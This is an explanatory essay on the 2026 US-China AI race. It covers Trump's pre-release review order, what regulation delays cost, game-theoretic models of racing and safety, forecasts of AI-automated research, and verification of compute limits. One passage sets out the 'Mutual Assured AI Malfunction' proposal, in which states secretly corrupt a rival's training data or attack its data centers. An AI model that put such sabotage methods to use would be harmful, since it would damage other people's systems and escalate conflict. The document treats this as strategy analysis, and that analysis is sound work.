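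In May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an order inviting developers to submit their best models for government testing up to 90 days before release. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him on the morning of the planned signing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks raised fears that the voluntary review would harden into a licensing system and hand China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), though PYMNTS reports that Musk denied pressing the administration to shelve the order. Trump postponed it, and the version he signed in June cut the review to at most 30 days.

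After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios warned that tougher safety rules could slow American laboratories just as China was speeding up. By September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump said some guardrails were possible, "but whoever wins with AI wins" (*While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026)).

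Opponents of regulation have argued that it would hand the lead to China whether people thought the United States was years ahead, months ahead or almost level. A longer lead should make a given delay less dangerous, but the size of the lead seems to have had little effect on how often they made the argument.

### Who gains from the argument

Many of those who make this argument would benefit from lighter rules even if China had no AI companies. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran television ads about the race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the White House's AI plan, and cited the rivalry to support its requests, including one for looser copyright rules. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. The fund opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

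Supporters of regulation have interests too. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI favored the order that Trump postponed. Large companies can afford a government review more easily than new competitors can. Transformer, which documented much of the lobbying against regulation, discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether rules would make the United States lose its lead.

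### How long rules and reviews take

California's SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models require documents, tests and incident reports, but they don't make developers wait for official approval. The leading laboratories already did much of this work voluntarily. If it took 100 full-time employees who each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $50 million a year, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up could not afford this as easily, but both laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers of very large models.

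A review before release can cause a longer delay. The table compares several official reviews and interventions with delays that companies chose themselves.

| Case | Delay | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, from announcement to full release, 2019 | Almost 9 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-4, from end of training to release, 2022–23 | About 7 months | OpenAI |
| Google's Bard chatbot, from US to EU release, 2023 | Almost 4 months | Google, after privacy regulators raised concerns |
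| Claude Mythos Preview, from internal use to public release of a comparable model, 2026 | 15 weeks | Anthropic |
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 18 days | US Commerce Department |
| Review under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Developer and US government |

The companies chose the longest delays themselves. They spent some of this time on safety, but they also had to improve their products and prepare enough chips to serve customers. A government review that ran alongside this work might add little or nothing to the total delay.

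It would add more delay if a company wanted to release a model quickly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. A company working that fast could be delayed by most of the 30 days.

The 30-day limit in the June order also does not cover every possible delay. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), counts the days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. It sets no deadline for officials to decide whether a model is powerful enough to need the review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release plans should allow for the 30 days.

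### When delays add up

A 30-day review postpones every release by 30 days, but the delay does not grow if researchers keep working on the next model in the meantime. If they have to stop during each review, every release adds another 30 days to the delay.

Suppose an American company would release a model every three months if no review were required, and a Chinese rival reaches each level six months later. The table gives the month in which each company would release a model at each level, counting 30 days as a month.

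| American release | No review | Review, research continues | Review, research stops | Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Fourth | 12 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Sixth | 18 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Eighth | 24 | 25 | 32 | 30 |

If research continues, the American lead shrinks from six months to five and stays there. If research stops, the lead disappears by the sixth release, and the Chinese company is two months ahead by the eighth. This example assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on American releases.

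A slow government agency could turn the first kind of delay into the second. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. An agency that reviewed one model at a time and took a month on each would finish only three in that period. At that rate, the wait would grow by three months every quarter, so the agency would need enough staff to review several models at once to keep delays short.

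The effect of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. In June 2026 Sacks put it at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*), and later estimates put the best Chinese model three to six months behind. A fixed 30-day delay is shorter than any of these, but the original 90-day review could have erased a three-month lead in public releases. Even then, the American company would have the better model in its laboratory and could use it for research.

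### China also makes its companies wait

Chinese companies need official approval before they launch a public chatbot. Officials have up to 30 working days to register an algorithm after they receive a company's complete documents, and the separate security assessment can take longer. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review and that the whole process had taken months. Baidu had to wait more than five months after presenting Ernie Bot to open it to the general public, although officials were still writing the rules for part of that time.

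Chinese developers have nevertheless narrowed the gap with the United States. This is good evidence that a country can require approval before launch and still make rapid progress in AI. It is weaker evidence about the effects of stricter safety rules, because Chinese officials look mainly for forbidden content and leave research models alone. Chinese AI might also have improved faster without the rules. Harsher intervention can clearly hurt an industry, since Beijing's crackdown on its largest internet companies, which began in late 2020, helped wipe more than $1 trillion off their market value.

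American delays may also slow Chinese companies, because they cannot distill a model until they have access to it. According to an analysis summarized in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), China's advances are closely tied to the pace of American progress. To the extent that this is true, a pause in American releases would shorten the US lead by less than the length of the pause. But counting on this would be risky, because it is very uncertain how much distillation matters.

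### Is Europe a warning?

Europe was behind in AI long before the EU's AI law took effect, though opponents of regulation often cite it as an example because the EU has the broadest AI law and no company at the frontier. The prospect of the law may have put off some investors earlier, but OpenAI had already built GPT-3 when the EU proposed the law.

Europe's other disadvantages are older and larger. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found that the EU raised only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States and 40% for China. The United States and China also hold all but about 18% of the world's AI compute. And a European start-up that wants to grow has to deal with many languages and 27 national legal systems.

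Britain and Japan had no law like the AI Act while the United States and China pulled ahead, yet both are far behind too. A country that lacks enough capital and chips can fall behind even without strict AI rules.

Regulation has still probably made Europe's position worse. Draghi himself criticized the burden, counting about 100 EU laws that focus on technology. Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, led European companies to cut their stored data by 26% and their computing by 15%, compared with similar American companies. Those effects are large, but most of the companies were not AI developers, so the study can't show how much of Europe's lag in frontier AI comes from regulation.

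Strict rules on products can also make a region's consumers wait without slowing the foreign companies that develop those products. European privacy rules kept Google's Bard chatbot from European users for almost four months, but Google could keep improving it in California.

### What stricter rules could cost

The best argument against regulation is that rules the United States does not have yet could delay its models long enough for China to catch up. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs about ten months after it accepts an application, and on urgent ones after about six. Either period could exceed the American lead, and drug companies must also run trials before they apply.

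Some bills in Congress would go further than the June order. The delay from the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would depend on how quickly officials decided. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models improve could cause delays that add up over time, as a review that stops research would. Those delays could help China in the race unless it accepted similar limits.

Liability could also cost companies far more than current fines. A company that had to pay for an accident causing $1 billion in damage would owe 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company would have a strong reason to prevent accidents, but it might also abandon useful products, or stop publishing open-weight models because it could not control how others used them.

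According to Kahn, Sacks also worried that a later administration could easily make the voluntary review mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that this could happen, but they think the alternative is worse. Without settled rules, officials negotiate with each company privately and can change their terms at any time. The Commerce Department did not need an AI law to force Fable 5 off the market. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that businesses may hesitate to use new models without knowing how risky the models are, and that a government without a plan would probably overreact to a serious AI attack.

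### Rules that could protect the lead

How much harm losing the lead would do depends on what the lead is for. Arbel and Tokson think it is worth having, but that governments should still weigh costs and benefits as they do for drugs, cars and power plants. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would object that even a one-month lead could be decisive. But they also have more reason to worry about theft, because a rival that stole the right model could start its own explosion.

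Arbel and Tokson warn that security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers, partly because the companies are in a hurry. A company bears the whole cost of better security, while the whole country shares the benefit of keeping a model from China. Companies may therefore spend too little unless the government requires more.

Suppose the American lead is six months and the theft of one model would erase it. A security rule that delayed American developers by one month would be worth the delay if it cut the chance of that theft by more than about 17 percentage points. If China lacked the chips to make full use of a stolen model, theft would do less damage, and the rule would have to cut the chance of theft by more to justify the delay. But the same defenses could also protect later models without delaying each one by another month.

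## How does the fear of being surprised change what both countries do?

A government that fears a surprise has good reason to prepare for one, but its rival may see the preparations as a threat and respond in kind. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. For example, the United States restricted chip exports as a precaution, and China responded by trying to make its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will find Chinese AI harder to slow down and track, and will have more reason to fear it.

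AI makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading. Washington and Beijing could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and in a crisis each might expect to win.

Fear can also keep a country racing against a rival that is far behind. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it thought Germany might build one first. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

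### Trading safety for speed

A developer that fears coming second may also take less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
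- µ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can win by skipping precautions.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each team chooses the safety level *s* that gives it the highest expected payoff, given what the others choose.

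If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, µ = 2) each know only their own capability, the best choice for each is *s* = *c*/2. A team with a capability of 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.2, the chance of disaster rises to 70%, because the rival could score 1.2 by taking no precautions, and any safety level above 0.3 would put the stronger team at risk of losing. But if the rival's capability were 0.2, the stronger team could take every precaution and still win.

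Learning about a rival can therefore make a team more careful or less careful. In this example the bad outcome is more common, because two random capabilities between 0 and 2 are less than 1 apart three times out of four. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1:

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
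|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know its own strength has no reason to cut safety. When µ is 2, cutting safety by one percentage point raises the team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

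Openness compares better with secrecy when the teams are less hostile to each other. If enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams know both. Armstrong and colleagues also found that reducing enmity always reduces the danger, and they suggest joint projects and shared discoveries as ways to reduce it.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A country that waits gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if its rival causes the catastrophe.

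### When openness helps

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues added a quantity *m*, which they call decisiveness. If two countries have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

A country that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10.

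Whether openness helps depends on decisiveness (*m*), or how strongly a lead in capability determines who wins. For one pair of bitter rivals, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer until *m* reached about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Above that, it was safer for each country to know only its own capability. Openness helps when luck matters a great deal, or when it reveals a gap too wide for the weaker country to close. But when the rivals are close and a small lead almost guarantees victory, openness leads both to cut safety.

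Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with two historical cases. During the missile gap, American officials wrongly thought they were far behind a secretive rival. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. The cases show that the effects are possible, but they don't test the model because the researchers chose them as examples.

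American and Chinese developers are only a few months apart, so the danger of openness depends on how decisive the two governments think a small lead would be. That belief can change quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, American and British officials were confident a bomb would work and put speed and secrecy first.

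Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about AI could have the same effect. They cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all jobs by 2060. Some forecasters now expect this far sooner.

### How a few months could become decisive

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

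The forecasters now think AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029.

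If automated research makes progress ten times as fast as before, and Chinese developers automate theirs four months after the Americans, that four-month lag would contain 40 months of progress at the old pace. At the twofold speedup METR estimated for Anthropic, it would contain only eight. A lag that matters little today could therefore give the leader a decisive strategic advantage without getting any longer.

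The forecast is uncertain. The group's methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the first milestone, and the main evidence comes from one company. The group has also been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. But METR's estimate puts the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the same scenario.

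Others reply that copying and espionage would soon erase such a lead. Lifland and colleagues themselves expect that if an American company trained an AI that good in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. But a stolen model would lack any improvements made after the theft. If the leader's research ran at ten times the old pace, a model stolen a month ago would be missing what used to be ten months of progress, and China would have fewer chips to run it on. Ordinary copying would also become harder if American companies kept their best systems for their own research.

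Slow adoption would give the follower some time. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. If an AI designs a better missile, a factory still has to build it. This delay offers much less protection against cyberattacks, because an attacker can use new software immediately.

### Racing, sabotage and stronger defenses

One response is to race for a lead so large that no single surprise could erase it. Its supporters assume that the United States should race no matter what China does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by refusing to cooperate. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely. The United States could then spend more and take greater risks without gaining much of a lead.

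A larger margin may not be safer either. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wide gap reduces the danger between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise concludes that a moderately hostile follower won't use a risky technology before it catches up. A bitter enemy that expects to lose has less reason to be careful.

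*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI and proposes that rivals deter each other with threats of sabotage, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that saw its rival making a bid for dominance would start by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data center's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the site.

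Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think neither country could protect a project meant to achieve AI dominance. Data centers above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and underground ones can take three to five times as long to build. If both governments understood this, neither would risk trying. To keep the threat of attack from starting a war, the three want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

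Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough and think leaders would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power. Two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, called their 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

The main difficulty is knowing when to act. A missile launch is visible, but an AI project may become a threat through a software improvement that outsiders cannot see. A government could act too late if it waits for proof, or attack an ordinary project if it acts on suspicion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help to hide sabotage. It also means a government could blame its rival for an accident.

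Stronger defenses would reduce the harm from a surprise without anyone having to predict it. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals to steer AI toward uses that favor defenders, but say that researchers don't yet know whether this can be done for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are pessimistic about some of the most important cases. Operators of power and water systems can't interrupt service, so they may leave software flaws unfixed for years, and an engineered disease could spread faster than scientists could develop a cure.

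Some defenses also create a security dilemma. A perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to limit missile defenses. A government can repair the software that runs a water system without alarming anyone, because the repair poses no such threat.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the fall of 2026, but their governments have put little in writing. The main document from Xi's September visit to Washington is a White House fact sheet issued on September 25, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the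 next meeting due by November. The fact sheet also announces a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's malfunctioning AI system for an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other.

The fact sheet also gives only the American account. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry did not adopt the term.

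Most of what is known about the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, comes from officials' statements. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

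Neither meeting produced a published limit on what either country may build.

### Agreed limits and how to check them

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed such limits for AI companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

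They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. On December 4, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A company at its limit could also keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, and perplexity would not capture those improvements.

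A limit that bound only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up, so a lasting agreement would have to include China. *The IAEA Solution* describes one bargain, in which the country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each would keep its promise out of self-interest, although whether this works depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are skeptical of voluntary pauses because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid. They argue that without verification, each country would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would do the same.

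Inspectors would have to check where the chips are, whether those chips are training new models, how capable each developer's unreleased models are, and how much research is being done by AI systems. Chips are the easiest of these to check, so many proposals begin by limiting compute.

Better software weakens a limit on compute. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer could get the same result with about 5,300 chips after one year and about 900 after two. Satellites can reliably find ordinary data centers with 10,000 or more chips, so the project would fall below that size within a year. Even if efficiency grew only fourfold, the developer would need just 8,000 chips after a year. To hold capability steady, the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring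 more small sites under inspection. An agreement that also restricted research would slow this process, but research would be even harder to monitor than chips.

Inspectors could learn more by examining code and experiments, but they would also see the secrets each country most wants to protect. Anthropic removed sensitive evidence even from METR's report on its research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied, an idea they call speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI inspector.

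Inspections could also reveal that the two countries are almost level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, knowing this makes a decisive race more dangerous, so inspections without enforceable limits could encourage both countries to speed up.
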